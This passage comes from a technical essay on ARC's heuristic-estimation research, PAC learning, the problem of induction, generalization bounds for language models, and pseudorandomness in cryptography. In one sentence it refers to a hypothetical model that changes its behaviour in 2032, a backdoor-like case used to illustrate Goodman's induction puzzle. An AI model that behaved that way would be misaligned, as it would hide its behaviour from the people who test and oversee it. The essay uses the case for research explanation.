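which is impossible for the average of a square. (Christiano and colleagues get −8,485 because they use 100 as the fourth moment.) In fact, the sixth moment of any such variable must be at least 103², or 10,609.

Maximum entropy doesn't supply a replacement. Giving a standard normal variable a one-in-a-million chance of jumping to 100 or −100 instead adds 100 to the fourth moment, as we need, and 1,000,000 to the sixth, but hardly changes the variance. Jumps to ±1,000 with a chance of one in 10 billion also add 100 to the fourth moment, but add 100 million to the sixth. As the jumps get rarer and larger, the distribution's entropy approaches that of a normal distribution, while its sixth moment grows without limit. No distribution reaches the maximum, so maximum entropy doesn't give us a best guess.

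In another case, a maximum-entropy guess exists but may take too long to find. Suppose we know everything about any five of six variables, but not how all six interact, and want the average of their product. Christiano and colleagues know of no way to approximate the maximum-entropy answer in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Avoiding impossible estimates of covariances slows the estimator by a manageable factor, but the researchers know of no way to avoid impossible estimates of higher moments without an exponential slowdown.

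### Arguments chosen to mislead

A valid argument can make an estimate worse by bad luck, as in the earlier sum A + B + C, but someone can also do this on purpose. Suppose a sum has a million terms, 500,600 equal to 1 and 499,400 equal to −1, for a total of 1,200. With no arguments, the estimate is 0. If an advocate selects 20,000 terms equal to 1 and calculates only those, the estimate rises to 20,000. Every calculation is correct, but the error has grown from 1,200 to 18,800.

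Using deduction rather than induction limits how much the choice of examples can mislead an estimate. Someone who assumed that the 20,000 terms were typical would estimate the total as a million. Christiano and colleagues explain that an inductive update depends on how people chose the examples, while a deductive update depends only on the values of the terms and the fact that they are part of the sum.

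An opponent can bring the estimate back to 0 by calculating 20,000 terms equal to −1, and the two can continue like this until the opponent has used all 499,400 negative terms. Until then, a debate in which both sides calculate the same number of terms always ends at 0, so it provides no information about the true total.

With an infinite sum, the debate may never settle. An example is the sum of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, where each term has a plus or minus sign determined by some computation with no apparent pattern. If the signs behave like coin flips, adding the terms in order gives a finite total. But the positive terms alone add up to infinity, and the negative terms to minus infinity. So one side can always push the estimate above 10, and the other can always bring it back below −10, using only correct calculations. Christiano and colleagues warn that such cherry-picking can prevent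 an estimator from reaching a reasonable estimate in any finite time.

They don't require estimates to settle in every case. They call a claim implausible if some set of arguments can push its probability as close to 0 as we like and no further argument can raise it again. They call an estimator sound if no true claim is implausible. An estimator whose probability for a true claim goes up and down forever can still be sound. But they point out that an estimator that always defers to the longest argument would also be trivially sound, because a longer argument can always override the earlier ones.

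*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* leaves open whether an estimator should account for being given only the positive terms. If it shouldn't, researchers need a separate measure of an argument's quality. Surprise accounting is a candidate, since a short reason why most terms are positive would score better than a long list of positive terms. Surprise accounting could help a search find good arguments, but it wouldn't stop a bad argument from skewing the estimate.

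### Errors that nobody can predict

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* looks for a general rule to guide merging. It starts from the principle of unpredictable errors, which states that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. For example, if an estimator could predict that its estimate was probably too low, the estimate should already have been higher.

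Iterated estimation is one way to make this formal. Let G(Y | Π) be the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π, and let Π′ be a part of that set. The property requires

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

In the square-root example, the estimate is 90.5 once the estimator has the digit for √101. At that point, its prediction of what it will estimate after it also receives the digit for √102 should be 90.5 too. The estimate will fall to 90, but the estimator can't predict this before it receives the digit.

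A second property, error orthogonality, requires that the estimator's other estimates also be of no use in predicting its error:

G((Y − G(Y | Π)) × G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0,

where Π₁ and Π₂ are parts of Π. For example, if the estimator has already used the digit for √101, then its estimate of that digit should provide no hint about whether its estimate of the whole sum is too high or too low.

Both properties are reasonable, but an estimator might satisfy them with a special case that checks whether the question is about one of its own future estimates and, if so, returns its present estimate. A programmer could add this without improving how the estimator merges arguments. The properties are also hard to use in designing an estimator, because they only constrain its answers to questions about its own code.

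The researchers therefore tried a more concrete requirement, which they call accuracy. They chose a distribution of problems and required the estimator's error to be uncorrelated with a given predictor X, meaning that the average of (Y − G(Y | Π)) × X over the distribution is 0. Suppose Y = 2a + 3b, where a and b are independent standard normal variables. The estimate 3b has the right average, but its error is 2a, which is correlated with a. Adding 2a to the estimate removes the correlation and here makes the estimate exact.

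Accuracy does supply a rule for merging. Linear regression, which finds the weighted sum of several estimates with the smallest mean squared error, always satisfies it. For example, if four jointly normal variables have mean 0, the average of their product is

c₁₂c₃₄ + c₁₃c₂₄ + c₁₄c₂₃,

where c₁₂ is the covariance of the first two variables, and so on. Suppose one argument calculates the sum of the first two products, and another calculates the sum of the last two. Adding the results would count the middle product twice. If the covariances are independent standard normal numbers, regression multiplies each result by 2/3 before adding. The merged estimate then counts the middle product 4/3 times and each of the others 2/3 times.

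To find the factor of 2/3, we need to count the products the two arguments share. With 20 variables there are 654,729,075 products, and a short argument can cover an enormous number of them. The researchers proved that this counting, which regression requires, is #P-hard. Their sampling method can estimate the overlap, but it may need exponentially many samples when two arguments are nearly identical. They also conjecture that no efficient method, linear or not, can merge such arguments accurately.

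Accuracy can also conflict with common sense. The researchers used regression to merge three estimates of a matrix's permanent, based on the row sums, the column sums and the sum of the whole matrix. For a 3 × 3 matrix with a single 1 and eight 0s, the row and column estimates are both 0, which is the correct permanent, and the whole-matrix estimate is about 0.008. The merged estimate subtracts a multiple of the whole-matrix estimate, so it is negative, although a matrix with no negative entries can't have a negative permanent.

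The researchers found a more natural way to merge estimates for matrices with no negative entries. They multiply the row and column estimates and divide by the whole-matrix estimate. This has the same form as the merged estimate for Hamiltonian cycles, and it correctly gives 0 for the matrix with a single 1. But it doesn't satisfy the accuracy requirement on any natural distribution that they know of, so the rule that seemed most reasonable to them fails their formal standard. They dropped the standard rather than the rule, also because the choice of distribution seemed arbitrary and they wanted a property that doesn't depend on one.

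They had no satisfactory replacement. Linearity and respect for proofs, two of the six properties from 2022, are not enough. Eric Neyman, one of the five researchers, had earlier used linear programming to build an estimator with both properties for boolean circuits, but uninformative arguments could change its estimates. In its summary of the work, ARC says that without formal properties, researchers are left with vague questions such as "What would a reasonable heuristic estimator do in this situation?" By 2024 ARC had mostly turned to modelling the values inside a network directly.

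### Is it the same problem?

Conflicting heuristic arguments are easier to handle than conflicting defaults. Two contradictory extensions can't be combined into a third. But the estimates 8 and 12.5 are only best guesses from part of the information about the graph, and a further estimate can use all of it. We can also compare rules for merging estimates by measuring their errors on thousands of small graphs, whereas Touretzky and his colleagues had no such test for whether George the chaplain drinks beer.

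However, we can't choose a merging rule from the true totals alone. On our three-vertex graph, ignoring the incoming edges comes closer to the true total, but on the reversed graph, ignoring the outgoing ones does. We can avoid this by averaging over many graphs, but then the best rule depends on which graphs we include, and it may take too long to compute. The old problem therefore returns in a milder form. Researchers can measure how well a rule works, but they still need judgement to invent one and to decide where it should apply.

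ARC's later work avoids part of the difficulty. Under the matching sampling principle, the estimator receives one explanation π instead of separate arguments from several people, and researchers judge the estimator by its average error. This lets them choose a distribution, a choice that the search for a universal merging rule was meant to avoid. Since the goal is accuracy, there is also no reason for a search for π to select only facts that push the estimate in one direction.

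But a single explanation can still leave out quantities, like the covariance of X and Z. For trained networks in general, ARC doesn't yet know what value an estimator should use for an untracked cumulant when 0 is a bad guess.

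## How did PAC learning make part of the problem of induction tractable?

ARC has no general rule for merging arguments, and the logicians had none for choosing between extensions. Learning from examples is also defeasible, but researchers found exact definitions and theorems for it by answering a narrower question than the one philosophers had been asking since the eighteenth century.

David Hume raised the problem of induction in 1739. If we have seen 500 ravens and all were black, why should we expect the next one to be black? The inference assumes that cases we haven't seen resemble the ones we have. Logic can't prove this, because the course of nature could change without contradiction. Experience can't support it without circularity, because arguing that the assumption will hold since it has held before already relies on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of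 Induction* surveys many proposed solutions, but a significant number of philosophers accept Hume's conclusion that the problem can't be solved.

### Valiant's definition

Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, defined learning as acquiring a program by any means other than explicit programming. His theory is now called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. In its usual modern form, the definition has these parts:

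- An unknown function f labels every input 0 or 1. It belongs to a known set of functions H, the hypothesis class.
- The learner receives m inputs with their labels. The inputs are independent draws from a distribution D, which the learner doesn't need to know.
- The learner outputs a hypothesis h. Its error is the probability that h gives the wrong label for a new input drawn from D.
- For every f in H, every D, and every choice of ε and δ above 0, the error must be at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.
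- The running time must be polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem.

The tolerance ε is needed because the sample may omit some rare inputs, and δ is needed because a random sample is occasionally very unrepresentative. Valiant's original version used one number for both tolerances, gave the learner only examples with label 1, and sometimes let it query an oracle about inputs it chose.

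Valiant illustrated the idea with an urn of marbles. If every marble is of a different kind, we learn almost nothing about the rest from a small sample. But suppose we know there are only 10 kinds. His bound then implies that, whatever the proportions, after about 2,900 draws there is a 99% chance that the kinds we have seen make up at least 99% of the marbles, so any kinds we missed are probably rare.

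### How many examples are enough?

For a finite class H, we can derive a sufficient number of examples in a few lines. Suppose the learner outputs any hypothesis in H that fits all the examples it is given, and call a hypothesis bad if its error is above ε.

1. A bad hypothesis fits one random example with probability below 1 − ε.
2. The examples are independent, so it fits all m of them with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm).
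3. H contains at most |H| bad hypotheses, so the probability that any of them fits all the examples is at most |H|e^(−εm).
4. This is at most δ if

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε.

Suppose each input consists of 20 bits and f is a conjunction, such as "x₃ AND NOT x₇". Each variable can appear as it is, appear negated, or be absent, so there are 3²⁰ conjunctions, or about 3.5 billion. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the bound is

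(20 ln 3 + ln 100)/0.05 ≈ (21.97 + 4.61)/0.05 ≈ 531.6,

so 532 examples are enough. There are more than a million possible inputs, and the learner needs to see only about one in 2,000 of them.

Reducing the chance of failure from 1% to one in a million raises the number of examples needed only from 532 to 716. Improving accuracy takes more examples, since halving the allowed error ε doubles the number.

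The learner also has to find a conjunction that fits, and trying all 3.5 billion would be slow. Valiant's method starts with a conjunction of every variable and every negated variable, then deletes whatever is false in an example with label 1. Suppose there are three variables and f is "x₁ AND NOT x₃". The input 110 has label 1, so the learner deletes NOT x₁, NOT x₂ and x₃. The input 100 also has label 1, so it deletes x₂. What remains is f. The method never deletes a part of f, so its hypothesis outputs 1 only when f does, and it fits the examples with label 0 as well. (Before the first example with label 1, the formula contradicts itself and always outputs 0. Adding this formula to H doesn't change the figure of 532.)

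The bound depends on the logarithm of |H|, which is proportional to the number of bits needed to specify a hypothesis. A conjunction over 20 variables takes 32 bits. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, argues that this comes surprisingly close to a mathematical justification of Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses. If every hypothesis in a class has a short description, the class is small, so few bad hypotheses can fit the data by luck. If H instead contains every function of 20 bits, the bound rises to about 14.5 million examples, roughly 14 times the number of possible inputs.

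The formula doesn't apply when H is infinite, but many infinite classes are still learnable. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures the size of a class by the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For example, the functions that output 1 on a single interval of the number line and 0 elsewhere have VC dimension 2. They can produce all four labellings of two points, but with three points, no interval can include the outer two and leave out the middle one. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues proved that a number of examples proportional to the VC dimension is enough to learn a class, apart from factors that depend on ε and δ. If the dimension is infinite, then for some distributions no finite number is enough.

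Even when a few examples determine the answer, finding it may take too much computation. Suppose H contains 2²⁵⁶ pseudorandom functions, one for each 256-bit seed. By the same formula, 3,642 examples are enough that almost any seed that fits them will predict new values well. But an efficient learner that could predict new values could also distinguish these functions from random ones, which we assume no efficient algorithm can do. Aaronson describes similar results for natural problems. For example, an efficient method for inferring the rules of a grammar from correct and incorrect sentences would break widely used ciphers.

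### Why the future resembles the past

Hume asked why unseen cases should resemble seen ones. PAC learning assumes that they do, in the sense that new inputs come from the same distribution D as the examples. The theorem is useful wherever this assumption holds, but it gives no reason to believe that the assumption holds for ravens.

A puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman shows why this assumption matters. Every emerald examined so far fits both "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are green until 2030 and blue afterwards". No number of examples from before 2030 can distinguish the two hypotheses. PAC learning avoids the problem only because its guarantee is limited to new emeralds from the same period, for which both hypotheses are right. ARC's imagined model that changes its behaviour in 2032 presents the same difficulty.

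Aaronson considers the assumption of a fixed distribution the theory's most serious drawback. It suits a student who prepares for an exam with last year's questions, but not a scientist like Einstein, who predicted phenomena unlike any observed before. Scientists make such predictions by finding explanations that also apply to new situations. Aaronson therefore posed the open problem of finding a mathematical model that "is to explanation as the PAC model is to prediction". ARC's programme is narrower, since it tries to explain computations that researchers can already inspect, not an unknown world.

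### Which hypotheses to consider

Valiant's learner must also be given H in advance. The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s, show why data alone isn't enough.

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the theorems with an example about oatmeal. Every morning for three days, we predict whether our oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only whether it was tasty on the previous days. There are eight possible histories. Any method of prediction makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. If all eight histories are equally likely, every method is therefore wrong half the time on average, even one that always predicts the opposite of what has usually happened.

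Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he still argues that we have no a priori basis for preferring one scientist's hypothesis to another's. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that he has not justified treating all histories as equally likely. Under that assumption, after two tasty breakfasts the next is exactly as likely to be tasty as not, and the same is true whatever the earlier breakfasts were like. In such a world there is nothing to learn, so every method does equally badly.

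A weaker result holds without the assumption. Any algorithm that uses only data does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. If f could be any function of 20 bits, even 524,288 examples, half of all possible inputs, can't guarantee an expected error below 1/4. The 532 examples are enough for conjunctions only because the learner has already ruled out nearly every possible function.

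Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that this doesn't make standard algorithms arbitrary, because most of them take two inputs, the data and a model (here, a hypothesis class or a prior distribution). We can then ask whether an algorithm makes good use of the model it is given. Choosing the hypothesis in H with the fewest mistakes on the examples comes with a guarantee, while choosing the one with the most mistakes doesn't. This is a convincing defence of the algorithms, but Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that someone still has to justify the model. They draw on work by Elliott Sober and Samir Okasha, who argued that every inductive inference needs some assumption but that no single assumption has to support them all. Evidence for one assumption can then come from an inference that relies on a different one. This replaces Hume's circle with a chain of justifications that may never end.

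### Changing the question

Gilbert Harman introduced PAC learning to philosophers in his Nicod lectures, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory*. Harman and Kulkarni's *Reliable Reasoning* later treated the problem of induction as partly a question about reliability, measured by a method's expected percentage of errors. This question has exact answers. A learner of conjunctions can know that 532 examples are enough without first refuting Hume's sceptic, who would still ask why tomorrow's inputs should come from the distribution D.

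By giving up on induction in general, Valiant could prove what his algorithms would do. Sandewall similarly gave up on commonsense reasoning in general and restricted his theorems to defined classes of worlds. Like PAC learning, ARC's matching sampling principle fixes a distribution, a tolerance and a computing budget, none of which Reiter's default logic had.

PAC learning had exact definitions from the start, so researchers could prove what was impossible as well as what was possible. Valiant proved in his first paper on the subject that three classes of formulas are learnable. He also argued that if good ciphers exist, some functions that are easy to compute are not learnable. Nobody can yet prove a comparable negative result about ARC's principle, because ARC hasn't defined "mechanistic".

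A PAC learner can justifiably generalize from its examples because H is limited, whereas the Alignment Research Center's estimators are not allowed to generalize from samples alone. That restriction would be right in Wolpert's setting, where every function is equally likely. But an estimator is given the whole computation and the input distribution, while a PAC learner is given neither f nor D.

### Bounds that were too large to explain anything

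Exact definitions did not ensure that PAC learning would explain the most successful learners. A network with a million 32-bit weights has 2^(32,000,000) possible settings, so ln|H| is about 22 million. If the network fits all 60,000 of its training images, solving the earlier formula for ε gives an error of at most 22,000,000/60,000, or about 370. An error rate can't be higher than 1, so this bound is true but useless, which researchers call vacuous.

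The VC dimension doesn't solve the problem. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image classifiers on randomly assigned labels, which the networks fitted almost perfectly. The same architectures generalize well when the labels are real. So the range of functions a network could represent can't by itself explain why training finds one that works on new images.

A better approach is to weight hypotheses unequally. Before seeing the data, we assign each hypothesis h a prior probability P(h) and allow it a share δP(h) of the total chance of failure. Repeating the derivation replaces ln|H| with ln(1/P(h)), so the bound is smaller for hypotheses we considered more likely. If we choose P(h) = 2⁻ᴸ for a network that can be compressed to L bits, ln(1/P(h)) is L ln 2. If our million-weight network compresses to 10,000 bits and δ = 0.01, its error is at most (6,931 + 4.6)/60,000, or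 about 11.6%.

PAC-Bayes theory extends this idea to probability distributions over hypotheses. In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used it to compute non-vacuous bounds for randomized networks with many more parameters than training examples. These bounds show that compressible networks generalize, but don't explain why training finds them.

*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) describes the search for meaningful bounds for language models as "notoriously difficult" and considers a smaller problem, choosing a prompt for a model whose weights stay fixed. Even this can give vacuous bounds. There are 10²⁵⁰ possible prompts of 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, so ln|H| is about 576. With 200 examples and equal weight on every prompt, the bound on the error is about 290%. A prior that favours plausible prompts can reduce the bound.

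*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bounds the loss of whole language models by counting the active features in a dictionary of their internal values instead of counting their weights. The loss is the average number of bits needed to encode the next token, so lower is better.

| Model | Calibration samples | Measured loss | Proven bound | Loss from random guessing |
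|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 200,000 | 7.37 | 14.84 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 Small | 32,000 | 7.37 | 20.11 | 15.62 |
| Gemma-2B | 200,000 | 6.43 | 13.60 | 17.97 |
| Gemma-2B | 32,000 | 6.44 | 15.42 | 17.97 |

Three of the four bounds are better than random guessing, which is progress for models of this size. But even the best bound is about 7 bits above the measured loss, so it accounts for less than half of the model's improvement over guessing.

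Researchers are still extending the theory four decades after Valiant's paper. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) covers training in which a program can check the model's answers. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) accounts for both the number and length of the training texts, and *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026) derives bounds from the quality of a network's internal representations instead of its parameters. This work has made the bounds much tighter than a count of the weights would give. However, a bound on a model's error doesn't describe the computation that produces its answers.

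## When is an assumption of independence justified?

Alan Turing once wrote a small program for a computer in Manchester that took any sixteen-figure number and returned another. He defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict the output for an untried number. *Pseudorandom Functions*, a survey by Bogdanov and Rosen, opens by quoting this challenge. Turing's program was deterministic, but someone who saw only its outputs might as well have treated them as random.

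The presumption of independence treats fixed facts about primes or logic gates as if they were independent random events. From the early 1980s, cryptographers worked out exactly when it is justified to treat the output of a procedure with a secret random input this way.

### Every efficient test

A generator G turns a random seed of λ bits into a longer string of n bits. A test T reads an n-bit string and either accepts or rejects it. Kalai (2025), in *Lecture 3*, of an MIT cryptography course, calls G pseudorandom if, for every test T of polynomial size, there is a negligible function μ such that, for every λ,

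|Pr[T accepts G(s)] − Pr[T accepts r]| ≤ μ(λ),

where s is a random seed and r is a string of n coin flips. The left side is the test's advantage. A function is negligible if it eventually falls below 1/p(λ) for every polynomial p. For example, 2^(−λ) is negligible, but 1/λ¹⁰ is not.

The definition has to cover every efficient test because a generator can pass many tests and still produce output that is easy to distinguish from a random string. If G writes out a random 128-bit seed twice, each of the 256 bits on its own is a fair coin flip. But a test that accepts when the two halves match always accepts G's output, and it accepts a random 256-bit string with probability only 2⁻¹²⁸.

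The limit on the test's size is also necessary. Without it, a test could try all 2¹²⁸ seeds and accept only the strings they produce, so no generator would pass. The advantage can't be exactly zero, because a test that guesses a single seed will occasionally be right.

The seed has to be random and unknown to the test, because a test for one fixed string could contain a copy of it. Similarly, Bogdanov and Rosen point out that it makes sense to ask whether a random member of a family of functions is pseudorandom, but not whether a single fixed function is.

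If a generator meets the definition, any efficient program can use its output in place of coin flips, for the same reason that pseudorandom inputs work about as well as random ones for sampling. Finzi and colleagues give the example of quicksort, a sorting method that makes random choices.

### Predicting the next bit

Nobody can try every efficient test, but Andrew Yao showed in 1982 that it is enough to consider tests that predict the next bit. A generator is pseudorandom exactly when no efficient algorithm, given the first bits of its output, can predict the next bit with probability noticeably above 1/2.

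One direction is easy, because anyone who can predict a bit can test a string by accepting it when the prediction is right. The other direction needs what cryptographers call a hybrid argument. According to Reyzin's *Notes for BU CAS CS 538*, Yao apparently found the proof after his paper came out and never published it.

Suppose a test T accepts the generator's m-bit output with probability ε more than it accepts a random string. We can turn T into a predictor:

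1. Let Hᵢ be a string whose first i bits come from the generator and whose other bits are coin flips, and let pᵢ be the probability that T accepts it. H₀ is completely random, and Hₘ is the generator's output.
2. The total change pₘ − p₀ is ε. It is the sum of m changes of the form pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁, so at least one of these is ε/m or more. Choose that i.
3. To predict bit i from the bits before it, guess its value with a coin flip, fill in the later bits with more coin flips, and run T on the result.
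4. If T accepts, keep the guess. If T rejects, predict the opposite.

T accepts more often when bit i is the generator's real bit, so acceptance is evidence that the guess was right. The prediction is correct with probability 1/2 + pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁, which is at least 1/2 + ε/m.

Suppose a generator turns two random bits a and b into the three bits a, b and a XOR b. Any two of the three are independent, so a test that checks only pairs can't distinguish them from random bits. But the number of 1s is always even, so a test that accepts strings with an even number of 1s accepts the generator's output every time and a random string half the time, giving ε = 1/2. The probabilities p₀, p₁ and p₂ are all 1/2, and p₃ is 1. The probability changes only at the third bit, which the predictor always predicts correctly.

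The predictor's edge can be small for longer strings. *Pseudo-Random Number Generators*, a set of Stanford course notes, gives it as ε/m, so for m = 1,000 bits and ε = 0.1, the predictor is right about 50.01% of the time. This still counts as a failure of the generator, because m grows only polynomially, so ε/m is negligible only if ε is.

Bits are independent fair coin flips if the earlier ones never help to predict the next with better than even odds. By Yao's theorem, if no observer with limited computing time can predict the next bit with noticeably better than even odds, then no such observer can reliably tell the bits from independent fair coin flips.

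### A huge random function from a short key

Nobody could write down a random function from 128-bit inputs to 128-bit outputs, because its table would have 2¹²⁸ entries. *How to Construct Random Functions* (Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, 1983) showed how to imitate one with a short key.

They start with a generator G that doubles the length of its seed, say from 128 bits to 256. Let G₀(s) be the first half of its output and G₁(s) the second half. To evaluate the function F_s on an input, start with the key s and read the input one bit at a time. For each 0, replace the current string by applying G₀ to it, and for each 1, by applying G₁. For example,

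F_s(010) = G₀(G₁(G₀(s))).

We can picture a binary tree with the key at the root and the function's values at the leaves. For 128-bit inputs the tree has 2¹²⁸ leaves, but computing any one of them takes only 128 runs of G.

A test of F_s may query it at any inputs, choosing each one based on the previous outputs. It must then distinguish F_s with a random key from a truly random function. The proof that no efficient test succeeds is another hybrid argument, which replaces the levels of the tree with truly random strings one at a time. On each level, q queries involve at most q points. If no efficient test has an advantage above ε against G, then none has an advantage above about kqε against F_s, where k is the number of input bits. With k = 128, a billion queries and ε = 2⁻⁸⁰, this bound is about one in 9 trillion.

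Bogdanov and Rosen describe how to authenticate messages with a pseudorandom function F_s. Alice and Bob share the key s, and Alice attaches the tag F_s(m) to each message m. If F_s were truly random, a forger would guess the tag of a new message with probability 2⁻¹²⁸. A forger who did noticeably better could be used as an efficient test to distinguish F_s from a random function, and pseudorandomness rules out such a test. Alice can therefore calculate as if the bits of the tags were independent coin flips, with a proven bound on her error.

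### The assumption underneath

That proof depends on the existence of a pseudorandom generator, which nobody has proved. Such generators exist if one-way functions do, and multiplying two large primes appears to be one-way. Pseudorandom functions exist if and only if one-way functions exist. Bogdanov and Rosen find this remarkable because hiding a key seems much easier than looking random in every respect.

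Proving that pseudorandom functions exist would also prove that P ≠ NP, which is still an open conjecture. If P equalled NP, computers could quickly find any solution that they can quickly check. A test could then tell whether a function is F_s or random by searching for a 128-bit key that produces three of its values. Such a key always exists for F_s, but the chance that one exists for a random function is at most 2⁻²⁵⁶. The converse is also open, since nobody knows whether P ≠ NP guarantees that one-way functions exist.

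No assumption is needed when samples only have to look independent to weaker tests. In the earlier sampling scheme, with points b + a, b + 2a, b + 3a and so on, a test that reads only two points cannot distinguish them from perfectly random numbers, however much computing time it has. But a test that reads the first three can detect that they are equally spaced.

### Structure plus noise

Most computations, unlike pseudorandom objects, have some structure that an efficient test can detect. Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan proved that any bounded function splits into a simple part and a remainder that a chosen class of tests cannot distinguish from noise (*Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution*, 2009).

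Let g be any function from a finite set of inputs to numbers between −1 and 1. Let F be a class of tests, here also functions with values between −1 and 1, and let ε be a tolerance. Then there is a function h, also between −1 and 1, such that:

- |E[f·g] − E[f·h]| ≤ ε for every test f in F, where the averages are over the inputs.
- h is a combination of at most about 1/ε² tests from F.

The second limit doesn't depend on the number of inputs or on how complicated g is. Trevisan and colleagues can also make the average of h exactly equal to the average of g.

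One of their two proofs builds h step by step:

1. Start with h = 0.
2. Look for a test f in F, or the negative of one, for which E[f·(g − h)] is above ε.
3. If there is one, add ε·f to h, cut off any values outside the range from −1 to 1, and return to step 2.
4. If there is none, stop.

To see why this stops, consider the mean squared difference between g and h, which starts at no more than 1. Leaving aside the cut-off, which takes a slightly longer argument, each addition lowers it by

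2ε·E[f·(g − h)] − ε²·E[f²] ≥ 2ε² − ε² = ε².

It can't fall below 0, so there are at most 1/ε² additions, or 100 for ε = 0.1.

For example, let the input be three random bits x₁, x₂ and x₃, each 1 or −1. Let g equal x₁ unless x₂ and x₃ are both 1, in which case g equals −x₁. If the only tests are the three bits themselves, then x₁ has a correlation of 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2 with g, and the other two have none. With ε = 0.1, the method adds 0.1x₁ four times and stops at h = 0.4x₁. This h reflects that g usually agrees with x₁, but it treats the exceptions as noise, even though x₂ and x₃ determine them completely.

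If we add the product x₁x₂ to the tests, its correlation with g is −1/2, so the method takes four more steps and reaches h = 0.4x₁ − 0.4x₁x₂. The fourth test detects structure in part of what looked like noise under the first three.

The simple function h can pass the tests even if it is wrong on every input. Suppose g assigns 1 or −1 at random to every 256-bit input, and the tests are all circuits of modest size. Then h = 0 almost certainly passes, because no such circuit can pick out inputs where h is too high more often than too low.

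The function h also can't always be simpler than the tests. Some functions look random to every circuit of a given size, but a somewhat larger circuit computes them exactly. If the tests include that larger circuit, h must be larger than the given size too. *Supersimulators* (2025) avoids this limit by letting the size of the tests depend on g, which gives a simple function that even tests much larger than it can't distinguish from g.

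### What this does for the primes

The theorem comes from number theory, where it turned one kind of heuristic reasoning about primes into a proof. *Dense Subsets of Pseudorandom Sets* (Reingold, Trevisan and colleagues, 2008) describes the underlying result, by Ben Green, Terence Tao and Tamar Ziegler. Suppose R is a pseudorandom set of numbers, possibly very sparse, and D contains a fixed share of R. Then there is a set M, containing a fixed share of all the numbers, that the tests can't distinguish from D.

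Green and Tao used an early form of this idea to prove that the primes contain evenly spaced sequences of every length, such as 5, 11, 17, 23, 29. Mathematicians already knew that every set with a fixed share of all whole numbers contains such sequences. The primes are too sparse for that theorem, but they make up a fixed share of a suitable pseudorandom set, so Green and Tao could extend the conclusion to the primes.

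This argument can't prove that there are infinitely many twin primes. It works for any set that contains a fixed share of the primes, and twin primes are a vanishing share, so it would work equally well if we removed every twin prime.

### Relations nobody could find

In both pseudorandomness and heuristic estimation, whether two things count as independent depends on the observer. Someone who has seen 499 bits of a pseudorandom string can do no better than assign the next bit a probability of 1/2, while someone with the seed can calculate it exactly. A heuristic estimator also starts at 1/2, and changes its estimate if it is given an argument that calculates the bit from the seed.

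No efficient test can find a useful relation in a pseudorandom string, and this includes tests that nobody has invented. A heuristic estimator, however, presumes independence because nobody has pointed out a relation, and one that is easy to find may still exist.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* draws a similar contrast with work by Boaz Barak, who asked for estimates that seem reasonable to a large class of observers chosen in advance. ARC's estimator only has to satisfy the observers it is given, in the form of arguments. Christiano and his co-authors hope this narrower goal will allow a much wider range of possible observers.

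An estimate that assumes independence also has to change correctly when an argument reveals a correlation. Christiano and colleagues consider a circuit whose output is the AND of k apparently unrelated bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. For k = 10, treating them as independent gives a probability of 2⁻¹⁰ that the output is 1. If someone then proves that two of the bits are almost always equal, the estimate should rise to about 2⁻⁹. Tao's informal rule is to treat events as independent once we have accounted for whatever causes the known correlation. The definition of pseudorandomness contains no such rule. If a cryptographer finds that two of a generator's output bits are almost always equal, the generator has failed and cryptographers usually replace it, whereas ARC has to estimate the behaviour of the network it was given.

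The decomposition theorem comes closer, because we can add a test and continue from the current h, as we did with x₁x₂. But to do this, we need to know the correlation between the new test and g. For a large circuit, we would normally measure this correlation by sampling, whereas ARC wants to deduce it. For the simplest test, f = 1, the correlation is the average of g, so the method needs as input the number that ARC is trying to estimate.

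ARC has already tried a closely related condition, the accuracy requirement that it later dropped. When the requirement covers a set of predictors, ARC calls it "multiaccuracy", a term from research on algorithmic fairness. Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan (2023) observe in *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* that multiaccuracy is equivalent to the condition that Trevisan and colleagues place on h. ARC was troubled by having to choose a distribution over mathematical problems, but the decomposition theorem avoids this difficulty because g comes with a distribution over its inputs.

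Complexity theorists have since strengthened the condition. In *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* (2025), the simple model passes even tests that take its assigned probabilities as input. *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (2025) applies the same ideas to property testing (checking whether a large object has some property by examining a small part of it). Both papers make the simple model more useful, but they still fix the class of tests in advance.

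### Differences too small to detect

Even a guarantee that a function is pseudorandom would leave some of ARC's questions open. Suppose we alter a pseudorandom function with 256-bit inputs and outputs so that it outputs 256 ones wherever it would have output 256 zeros. A test with a billion queries would almost never find a changed value, so the altered function is still pseudorandom. But the probability that some input gives all zeros is 0 for the altered function, compared with about 63% for a truly random function, which is the figure Christiano and colleagues derive for SHA-256.

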